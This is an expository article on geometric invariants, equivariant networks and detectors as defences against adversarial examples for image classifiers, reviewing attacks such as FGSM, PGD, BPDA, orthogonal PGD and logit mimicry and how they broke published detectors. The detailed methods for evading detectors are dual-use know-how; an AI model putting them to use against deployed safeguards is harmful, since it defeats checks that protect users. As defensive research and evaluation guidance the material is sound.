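# Geometric invariants as a defence against adversarial attacks on neural networks

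## Adversarial perturbations and what counts as a geometric invariant

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network give a wrong output. In the best-studied case, image classification, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, causing a network that had labelled it correctly to mislabel it. Geometric defences start from the idea that some properties of an image, or of the network's internal response to it, should stay fixed. For example, rotating a picture of a cat should not change its label, and pictures of cats should produce similar internal activity. Designers can build the network so that such a property holds. They can also measure the property on each incoming image and reject the image if the value looks abnormal.

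### Attacks and budgets

A classifier is a function f that maps an input x, here a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, to a label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an input x′ that lies close to x while the network's label for x′ differs from the true label of x. The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation. "Close" needs a norm, which fixes how to measure size, and a number ε, the perturbation budget. Two norms dominate the literature:

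- ℓ∞: the largest change to any single pixel, max |δᵢ| ≤ ε
- ℓ2: the ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread thinly over many. A common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 of 256 brightness levels. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values, so changing each by 0.031 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. The same ε therefore allows much larger perturbations under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. An ℓ∞ budget should sensibly stay at or below 0.5, because an attacker who may move each pixel by more than that can turn any image into uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning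 Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear score w·x to explain why such small changes do so much damage. A perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ, and the attacker gets the largest shift by setting every δᵢ to +ε or −ε to match the sign of the weight wᵢ. The shift is then εmn, where n is the number of weights and m their average magnitude, so it grows with the number of pixels even though the change per pixel stays tiny. With 3,072 weights of magnitude 1 and ε = 0.031, the score moves by about 95. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 2.

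Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the trick to carry over. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss L, the function that measures how wrong the network's output is for the true label y:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The attack needs only one gradient computation. For logistic regression, a linear model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ budget. On handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates this perturbation from the gradient at x, but the result is often good enough. At the same budget, a network with piecewise-linear units misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness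 of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation that works.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π projects the result back into the budget. For ℓ∞, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can restart it many times and keep the best result.

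Both formulas need the network's gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute it because he knows the architecture and parameters. In a transfer attack he cannot, so he builds the perturbation against a substitute network and submits the result to the target. This often works, since networks with different architectures tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples. An attacker can know every parameter of the network but nothing about a detector added to it. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) sort attackers by whether they have zero, limited or perfect knowledge of the detector. A non-adaptive attack ignores the defence, while an adaptive attack aims to defeat both the defence and the network.

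Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack matters as much as the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, a method known as adversarial training, which looks for parameters that minimise the loss on the worst perturbation of each training image. They then attacked this one network in several ways at an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels:

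| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. Someone who ran only the transfer attack from the clean-trained copy would have concluded that perturbations lower its accuracy by barely a point. Each figure is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the worst perturbation in the budget, because an attack tries only some of the perturbations. The 45.8% figure has held up fairly well, since Athalye and colleagues later attacked the same defence and reported 47%.

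Even two one-step attacks with the same ε can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked small MNIST networks with FGSM, which changes every pixel by ε, and with a variant that rescales the gradient so that only its largest entry reaches ε. An undefended network lost 23.2 points of accuracy to FGSM and 5.5 points to the variant. Both attacks stay within the same ℓ∞ limit, but the variant leaves most of the allowed change unused.

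### The strict and the loose sense of "invariant"

The strict sense comes from mathematics. In the nineteenth century Felix Klein proposed treating geometry as the study of whatever stays unchanged under a chosen set of transformations, and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, carry that programme over to neural networks. The transformations must form a group: doing one after another gives a transformation in the set, doing nothing belongs to the set, and every transformation has an inverse that undoes it. The four quarter-turns of a square image are a small example. The orbit of an image x is the set of all versions that the group can produce from it, in this case four rotated copies. A quantity I is invariant under the group G if

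I(gx) = I(x) for every g in G and every x

so it takes a single value on each orbit. Equivariance is the related property f(gx) = g f(x), where transforming the input transforms the output in a known, matching way.

Robustness to all perturbations of size at most ε cannot be an invariance of this kind, because those perturbations do not form a group. Two perturbations of size ε can add up to one of size 2ε. If a classifier kept its label under every such perturbation of every image, it would have to give all images the same label, since a chain of small perturbations can connect any image to any other. A defence based on strict invariance must therefore use some other group, such as rotations, and its designer has to hope that the symmetry also helps against perturbations outside that group.

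Some authors measure how close a network comes to strict invariance. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) searches for the smallest rotation, shift or other geometric transformation that changes the label a network gives an image. It measures the transformation's size along the surface that the transformed images trace out in pixel space. A network counts as more invariant when this smallest transformation is larger on average across images. The paper separates this score from robustness to additive perturbations, which can move an image in any direction in pixel space.

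In the loose sense, a geometric invariant is a regularity of clean data and does not involve a transformation group. For example, the features of clean images from one class may form a tight cluster or lie near a low-dimensional surface, and the defender expects adversarial images to break this pattern. The regularity is statistical and depends on the dataset and the network, so an unusual clean image can break it too.

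An invariant in either sense can be built in or monitored. A network satisfies a built-in invariant through its construction or training. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) studies networks whose layers are equivariant by design, while *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) describes a training method that pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. Monitoring an invariant leaves the network unchanged. The defender computes a score for every input, such as how much rotating the image changes the output, and rejects inputs whose score falls outside the normal range.

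It also matters whether the defender measures the invariant in input space or feature space. In input space, the defender works with the image itself, or with something in it such as the outline of an object. In feature space, the defender works with the network's internal activations, where each image is a point with one coordinate per artificial neuron. Feature space is attractive for monitoring because a perturbation that is tiny in pixels must become large enough somewhere inside the network to change the output. However, a large shift may not look abnormal, since the features of a perturbed cat image may land among those of ordinary dog images.

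Ismalej and colleagues measured such shifts on 48 small networks, three of them undefended and the rest adversarially trained on one of three attacks. They recorded how far a perturbation moves an image's features, relative to the typical distance between clean images, and how often the clean original remains among the perturbed point's ten nearest clean neighbours. The networks that lost the least accuracy to the attack they had trained on showed the largest shifts. Much of this reversal seems to come from comparing networks under attacks of unequal strength. When all were tested against FGSM at the largest budget, the FGSM-trained networks did better on both accuracy and shift. They lost 32.6 points of accuracy, with an average shift of 0.206, compared with 72.1 points and 0.300 for those trained on the weaker variant. The researchers suggest using geometric shift to detect attacks, but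 their displacement measure requires the clean original, which a detector in service would not have.

### A rotation-invariant rule with no safety margin

Suppose a classifier labels a point in the plane "outside" if its distance from the origin exceeds 1, and "inside" otherwise. This rule is exactly invariant under every rotation about the origin, without any training. Rotating the point (1.01, 0) by half a turn moves it a distance of 2.02, to (−1.01, 0), and its label stays "outside". Moving the original point just 0.011 straight towards the origin puts it at distance 0.999, and its label changes to "inside". The invariance protects the label against long moves around the point's orbit, which is a circle, but not against short moves to a neighbouring circle.

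Whether this flip is an error depends on where the correct boundary lies. If it lies at distance 0.5 and the classifier has mistakenly learned 1, the moved point still belongs outside, and the step of 0.011 is an adversarial perturbation. A monitor that rotates the input and compares the labels would not catch it, because every rotated copy of the moved point also lies at distance 0.999 and gets the same wrong label, "inside".

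Rotational symmetry guarantees that every point on the circle of radius 1.01 has the same safety margin, 0.01. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* derives a similar result for equivariant networks, that the margin between classes is constant across an orbit, but this does not prevent the margin from being very small.

Invariance and robustness are separate properties in general. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) illustrates this with a linear classifier given by a matrix A. How much a small perturbation can change the output depends on A's largest singular value, which is the most that A can stretch any direction. Invariance depends on the smallest singular value and the directions that A sends to zero. A matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 0 and another by 100 is invariant to changes in the first but magnifies changes in the second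 a hundredfold. Adding an invariance can even reduce the margin. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a case with two training images of d pixels in which requiring a linear classifier to ignore shifts reduces its best margin from 2 to 2/√d, or about 0.07 for a 28 × 28 image.

### What a monitored invariant has to guarantee

Let s(x) be the score that a monitor computes, and let it reject any input whose score exceeds a threshold τ. For the monitor to work as a defence, two premises must hold:

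- Clean inputs satisfy the invariant: s(x) ≤ τ for nearly every clean x.
- Every misclassified perturbation within the budget violates it: for every clean x with true label y, and every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, if f(x + δ) ≠ y then s(x + δ) > τ.

The premise about clean inputs is an ordinary statistical claim that a defender can check on a few thousand fresh images, provided that later images resemble them. The premise about perturbations is far more demanding because it covers every point in a high-dimensional region around each image, and a single misclassified point with a normal score refutes it.

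Tests on known attacks sample that region very selectively. When aimed at the network alone, FGSM and PGD use gradients to increase the loss, and their objective does not include s. If a monitor rejects every point they reach, the premise holds at those points, but other misclassified points within the same budget may still have normal scores. An adaptive attacker searches for these other points. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes, in general terms, between whether a route across the decision boundary exists within a given budget and whether a particular procedure can find it. Detection rates on a list of attacks measure how well the monitor handles those attacks, but the defender needs to know whether any misclassified point within the budget has a normal score.

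Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry, in which one successful attack breaks a defence but the defender must show that no attack can succeed. The defences they tested included a detector by Ma and colleagues (2018) that monitors the local dimension of the network's features. They reported 5% accuracy for it on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

### Scoring a detector

The definition of robust accuracy changes slightly when a defence can reject inputs. An attack succeeds only if the network misclassifies the perturbed image and the detector accepts it. The defender must also report how many clean images the detector rejects, since a detector that rejects everything would otherwise score perfectly.

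Most papers on detectors report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial input a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a rather poor measure of security. For example, a detector that scores nine tenths of adversarial images above every clean image and the remaining tenth below every clean image has an AUC of 90%, but an attacker who learns how to produce the remaining tenth gets through every time.

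The false positive rate at 95% detection shows this weakness. It is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects when the defender sets the threshold to catch 95% of the adversarial inputs in the test. For the imaginary detector this rate is 100%, because catching more than 90% of the attacks requires a threshold below the score of every clean image.

When attacks are rare, a detector with a low false positive rate can still reject more clean images than adversarial ones. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and has a 5% false positive rate will, over a million images, catch 950 of the 1,000 attacks and reject 49,950 clean images.

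## How an adaptive attack tests a defence

To find a misclassified image that a monitor accepts, an adaptive attacker turns the conditions the image must satisfy into a function and minimises it by gradient descent. Much of the difficulty is in choosing that function, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong.

### Fooling the classifier and the monitor together

Against a monitor with score s and threshold τ, the attacker wants an image x′ within ε of x that the network gives a wrong label t of his choosing, with s(x′) ≤ τ. Without the monitor, he would minimise a loss and project each step back into the budget. The monitor adds a condition that he cannot enforce by simple projection, so the traditional approach folds it into the objective:

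minimise L(f, x′, t) + λ · s(x′)

Here L is small when the network labels x′ as t, and λ sets how much weight the monitor receives. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain why this often fails in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The search may push the monitor's score far below τ while the network still labels the image correctly. They call this perturbation waste, because it uses up part of the allowed perturbation on a condition already met. The attacker does not know a suitable λ in advance, and the best value can change during the search.

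The range of weights λ that works for an attack can be narrow, as an example with a two-pixel image shows. Suppose the gradient of the classifier's loss for the wrong label is u = (1, 0) and the gradient of the monitor's score is v = (−8, 6). A step of −αu lowers the loss by α but raises the score by 8α. A combined step of −α(u + λv) changes the loss by −α(1 − 8λ) and the score by −α(100λ − 8), so both fall only if λ is between 0.08 and 0.125. At λ = 1, the score falls by 92α but the loss rises by 7α, which moves the image further from the wrong label.

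Selective gradient descent, one of two methods that Bryniarski and colleagues propose, does away with λ. At each step the attacker follows the classifier's gradient if the label is not yet t, and the monitor's gradient if it is. The relative size of the two gradients stops mattering, but consecutive steps can still undo each other when the gradients oppose. Their orthogonal method removes from each step the part that lies along the other gradient:

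u⊥ = u − (u·v / v·v) v

In the two-pixel case, u⊥ = (0.36, 0.48), which is perpendicular to v. A step of −αu⊥ lowers the loss by 0.36α and, to a first approximation, leaves the score unchanged. If u and v pointed in exactly opposite directions, u⊥ would be zero and the search would stall, even if a longer route led to an evasive image.

Bryniarski and colleagues tried the methods on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. An attack succeeded only if the network gave the chosen wrong label and the detector, set to reject 5% of clean images, accepted the result. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, the success rates were:

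| Detector | Property monitored | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Activations resembling those of trapdoors planted in training | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activation patterns in the network's dense layers | At most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second network that uses a wavelet transform | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
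| SPAM steganalysis | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | Not run | 98.8% |

At a budget of 0.031, every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The steganalysis result is less direct than the others because that detector was reimplemented with a small neural network in place of its original classifier.

The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector is the most geometric of the four. Its designers assumed that adversarial images lie near highly curved parts of the decision boundary, so that a small shift of the boundary changes their labels. The attacks found many misclassified images whose labels did not change under such a shift. Someone who had tried only the orthogonal method at the smaller budget would have concluded that Dense Layer Analysis stops most attacks, but the simpler selective method evaded it 83% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying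 their method blindly to new defences.

### Why a failed gradient attack proves little

PGD can fail because no adversarial image exists within the budget, or because the gradient does not lead to one. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design makes the gradient useless to the attacker even though the adversarial images still exist. They found three causes and a way for the attacker to get around each.

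Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step function or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. A network with this encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the designers' own attack at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the network's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. They call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

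Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, such as resizing and padding each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw applies only to that draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws. It reduced the accuracy of one such defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 32.8% to 0%.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence puts the image through a long chain of computations, as some forms of test-time purification do. The attacker can often avoid differentiating through the chain by rewriting the problem in terms of another variable, one that generates only images the chain leaves unchanged.

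Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that an attack has failed for reasons of this kind:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. PGD should beat FGSM, and if it does not, it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. An attacker who knows the parameters can run every attack available to an outsider.
- An attack with no limit on its budget fails on some images. Such an attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
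- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The evaluation of thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed the second of these signs. The network kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under perturbations transferred from another network. With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had made the network less robust because it had been trained only against a weak attack.

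These checks show when a search is going badly, but they can miss a search that successfully optimises the wrong objective.

### The record from 2017 to 2026

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker ignored the detector and used a stronger attack on the network. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five gave no added robustness, three gave a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple datasets.

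The most resistant of the ten detectors ran the network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, a technique called dropout, and rejected images on which the runs disagreed. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack combined the classifier and the detector in one function, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They traced the failure to the scale of the disagreement score, which varied too much for any single weighting to work. They then removed the score from the objective and looked for perturbations that made many random versions of the network agree on the wrong label, leaving no disagreement to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 had to be about five times as large to evade the detector, but people still could not see them.

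In 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted by the ICLR conference, excluding those with formal proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept their claimed accuracy.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined, including one built on the Max-Mahalanobis loss, without needing new techniques. The designers had commonly reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to attack their own. One of the thirteen defences replaced the network's activation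 function with one designed to make gradients useless. Averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around each image reduced the accuracy of its adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field as still caught in this cycle, with no defence that combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness. However, the counts do not come from a random sample of defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas, although they reported every one they chose. They also do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. The record does justify a low opinion of detection rates measured only against the designer's own attack.

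### One detector followed through: stability under noise

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a detector based on the plausible assumption that a little random noise should leave a network's prediction on a clean image unchanged but move its prediction on an adversarial image back towards the true class. This is a geometric invariant in the loose sense, a property of the region around each image.

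The test uses the logits, the scores z₁, z₂, … that a network gives each class before converting them to probabilities. Let y be the predicted class and let Gᵢ(x) = z_y(x) − zᵢ(x) be its lead over class i. The detector adds random noise η many times and computes how much the lead shrinks on average:

Dᵢ(x) = Gᵢ(x) − E[Gᵢ(x + η)]

The test standardises each Dᵢ against clean images and rejects the input if any standardised value is too large. Roth and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-10 it detected 99% of PGD perturbations while rejecting under 1% of clean images. They also stated that an adversary who knew of the defence could not evade it.

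Tramèr and colleagues found none of the usual warning signs in the published evaluation, so they examined the formula itself. Dᵢ can be large because the original lead is unusually big or because little of it survives the noise. Suppose the network's lead for "dog" over "cat" on clean dog pictures is typically 10 and drops to 9 under noise, so D is 1. PGD pushes a cat picture as far as it can towards "dog", giving a lead of perhaps 30 that drops to 12 under noise, so D is 18. An attack that seeks the smallest sufficient perturbation stops just past the boundary with a lead of 0.5, and noise then puts "cat" ahead by 5, so D is 5.5. The detector catches both attacks. Averaging PGD over noise helps more of the lead survive, but the lead is still conspicuously large.

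The obvious adaptive attack therefore optimises the wrong quantity. The attacker needs a lead as large and as stable as that of an ordinary dog picture. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise the distance between its logits and those of the adversarial image, ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖². The resulting images always fooled the classifier, and detection fell to 17%. A version of the test with ten sources of noise, which needs thousands of runs of the network for each image, detected only 10%. When they also averaged the new objective over noise, detection fell to 0%. They give the original claim for the network they attacked, a wide residual network, as 71.4% rather than the headline 99%, so the fall is smaller, but the outcome is nearly the same.

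Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently arrived at nearly the same attack. Their logit mimicry computes the average logits of clean images in the target class, with and without noise, and steers the perturbed image towards both averages. They also trained a small neural network on the same logits to see whether a more flexible detector would do better. The detection rates on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, one setting of the noise and a 5% false positive rate, were:

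| Attack | Statistical test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| On the network alone | 99.9% | 100% |
| Averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The middle row shows the attack that Roth and colleagues suggested for an informed adversary. With the strongest noise that Hosseini and colleagues tried, the statistical test still detected 88.2% of the attack's adversarial examples. An evaluator who used only this attack could honestly call it adaptive and wrongly conclude that the defence works.

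Hosseini and colleagues retrained a detector on the new attack, and it caught 62.7% of mimicry images. When they attacked the retrained detector, its detection rate dropped to 1.7%. After many rounds of alternating attack and training, the final detector caught only 2.9% of new adversarial images while rejecting 5% of clean ones. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes a similar contest between attack and detector as a general training method. The result of Hosseini and colleagues applies to detectors that receive only logits, so it does not rule out success with richer inputs.

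Tramèr and colleagues' explanation of the failure is relevant to every monitored invariant. A network can classify accurately even if this kind of noise stability doesn't distinguish genuine images from adversarial ones, so an attacker can restore the stability and keep the wrong label. A property that the network needs to classify correctly would be harder to fake. They add that logit matching would probably fail on an adversarially trained network, where small perturbations cannot easily reproduce another class's logits. They leave open how well the noise test would work on such a network.

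### A hidden rotation and the Fisher information

A different kind of defence tries to mislead the attacker about which direction to take. Naddeo, Bouaynaya and Shterenberg, in *An Information Geometric Perspective to Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, start from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the network's class probabilities p(y|x) change as the image moves in each direction:

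G(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) ∇ₓlog p(y|x) ∇ₓlog p(y|x)ᵀ

A small perturbation δ changes the output by approximately ½ δᵀG(x)δ, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. Among perturbations of a given ℓ2 length, those along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue change the output most. A spectral attack takes one step in that direction.

The defence multiplies every image by a fixed random orthogonal matrix Q before training and before each prediction. This rotates the space of pixel values, not the picture. The result looks like static to a person, but the distances between images stay the same. Naddeo and colleagues argue that the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix also stay the same while its eigenvectors rotate, so an attacker working from a network trained without Q picks the wrong direction.

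Naddeo and colleagues measured the share of originally correct predictions that an attack overturned, allowing perturbations up to 30% of the image's ℓ2 length. On CIFAR-10, FGSM overturned 25% of them against the rotation defence, and the spectral attack overturned 24%. Against a rival defence that shrinks the eigenvalues, the same attacks overturned 49% and 38%. The rotation also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93% to 77%, which they attribute to an architecture tuned for ordinary images. They compare Q to an encryption key, but report no attack by someone who has it.

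Let h be the network trained on images rotated by Q, so that the complete classifier is F(x) = h(Qx). By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the original image is Qᵀ∇h(Qx). Anyone who knows Q can compute this gradient and run PGD, treating the rotation as one more layer. Q also preserves ℓ2 length, so every perturbation of the rotated image corresponds to an equally long perturbation of the original. Apart from the limits on pixel values, the rotation therefore adds nothing to the ℓ2 safety margin of h. Carlini and Wagner tested ten defences, including a similar one that blurred each image before classifying it. They treated the blur as an extra layer, and the average distance to an adversarial image did not increase.

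The argument about eigenvectors has another weakness. If h had learned exactly the same function as the ordinary network f, but in rotated coordinates, then h(Qx) would equal f(x) for every image, and any perturbation that fooled f would also fool the defended classifier. Any protection measured in the experiments must therefore come from h having learned a different function, presumably because scrambling the pixels destroys the local patterns that convolutional networks use.

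The remaining possible protection is to keep Q secret. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a network's weights secret, but say a convincing evaluation should let the attacker know the architecture and training method and submit queries. An attacker with queries can estimate gradients from the classifier's outputs without learning Q. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks using only the final label can match gradient attacks if they run long enough. Keeping Q secret may therefore slow the attack, but it doesn't remove the misclassified images.

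### AutoAttack and the yardstick of adversarial training

Hand-built attacks make defences hard to compare because the results depend on the attacker's skill and patience. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is a standard set of four attacks that don't need tuning for each network. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, one searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary, and one uses random search without gradients. Auto-PGD, as Aldahdooh and colleagues describe it, adds momentum to the PGD step, adjusts the step size during the attack based on the overall budget, and restarts from the best point found.

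An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each fool the network on a different 40% of the images, accuracy is 60% under either attack alone but 20% when both are counted. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image this way for any collection of attacks.

AutoAttack is a minimum test. A classifier that fails it is not robust at the tested perturbation budget, but one that passes may still fall to an attack designed for that classifier. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that automated attacks are hard to apply to detectors, because detector scores are not part of the standard attack objective. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied.

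Adversarial training is the natural comparison for geometric defences because it has held up under adaptive attacks. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. A geometric defence that scores below 47% under an adaptive attack at this budget does worse than a method published in 2017. Later adversarially trained networks are much more accurate, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at the nearly identical budget of 8/255.

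*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training scales poorly with model size, lowers accuracy on clean images, and does not carry over from one type of perturbation to another. A geometric method could be worth having if it eased any of these problems, even if it scored no higher than adversarial training. If the method is combined with adversarial training, it should be compared with adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding did not improve on adversarial training in that comparison.

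## Networks with rotation and scale symmetry built in

Adversarial training makes a network robust by training it on attacked images. A designer can instead build a symmetry into the network's layers, so that the symmetry holds regardless of the training data. The simplest case is rotation by quarter turns, which map the pixel grid of a square image exactly onto itself.

### Group convolution with quarter turns

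An ordinary convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights (a filter) across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products, and these sums form a feature map. The weights are the same at every position, so shifting the image shifts the feature map. Rotating the image does not simply rotate the map, because the filter does not rotate with the image. For example, a filter that responds to vertical edges misses an edge that has become horizontal.

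Group convolution, which Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced in 2016, uses each filter ψ in four orientations. The first layer turns an image x into four feature maps, one for each orientation k = 0, 1, 2, 3:

F(u, k) = Σᵥ x(u + v) ψ(R⁻ᵏv)

Here u is a position in the image, v runs over the cells of the filter, and R is an anticlockwise quarter turn. Take a filter that subtracts the left column of a 2 × 2 patch from the right column. On a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, its four orientations give 2, 0, −2 and 0. After a quarter turn of the patch they give 0, 2, 0 and −2. The same numbers appear, moved one place along. For a whole image, each map also rotates:

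F′(u, k) = F(R⁻¹u, k − 1)

where F′ belongs to the rotated image and k runs in a cycle, with 0 following 3.

Later layers receive four maps instead of one image, so their filters need a weight for each orientation at each position. The layer makes four copies of each filter, rotating each copy a quarter turn from the last and shifting its orientation index by one. The rule above then holds for the layer's output too, and it still holds after an activation function that acts on each value separately.

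Finally, the network takes the maximum or mean over all positions and four orientations. Rotating the image by a quarter turn only rearranges these values, so the pooled result stays the same. In the small example, the maximum is 2 before and after the turn. A classifier that uses only these pooled values is exactly invariant under quarter turns.

Small design choices can make the symmetry inexact. Many networks shrink their feature maps by keeping every second value. In a row of five values, this keeps positions 1, 3 and 5 whichever end the counting starts from. In a row of six, it keeps 1, 3 and 5 from one end but 6, 4 and 2 from the other, so a rotated image loses different values. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) reports that making the input one pixel larger can leave common architectures only approximately equivariant, and that networks can learn to break the symmetry as a result.

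Scale symmetry is harder to build in than rotation symmetry. The usual method resizes the image by several fixed factors, applies the same convolution to each version, and resizes the results to a common size before combining them. However, a finite list of factors does not form a group, because repeated enlargement soon produces a factor outside the list. Shrinking an image also discards detail that enlarging it cannot restore.

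### Rotation attacks and pixel attacks in 2018

In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) compared three rotation-equivariant designs with ordinary networks. Their G-CNNs used group convolution with quarter turns and mirror reflections. Harmonic networks (H-Nets) use filters built from circular waves to cover all angles, and oriented response networks (ORNs) rotate their filters during convolution. They matched the networks' parameter counts on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

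Their geometric attacks rotated images by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels in each direction. They also ran stAdv, a white-box attack that slides pixels short distances to distort the image locally. The table gives the average share of attacks that fooled each network, leaving out images it already misclassified:

| Dataset | Network | Rotation | Shift | Both | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
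| MNIST | Ordinary | 1.2% | 2.6% | 6.2% | 92.6% |
| MNIST | G-CNN | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 80.1% |
| MNIST | H-Net | 4.8% | 17.6% | 20.5% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 77.9% | 88.8% | 88.4% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | G-CNN | 52.1% | 66.5% | 70.1% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 6.5% | 3.4% | 6.8% | – |
| ImageNet | ORN | 5.4% | 4.3% | 5.7% | – |

The G-CNNs resisted small rotations and shifts better than the ordinary networks. Their built-in rotation symmetry covers only quarter turns, so it does not guarantee resistance to a turn of 10 degrees. The H-Net did worst on rotations, although it is meant to cover every angle. Sharing filters across orientations may help a network learn features that tolerate small turns.

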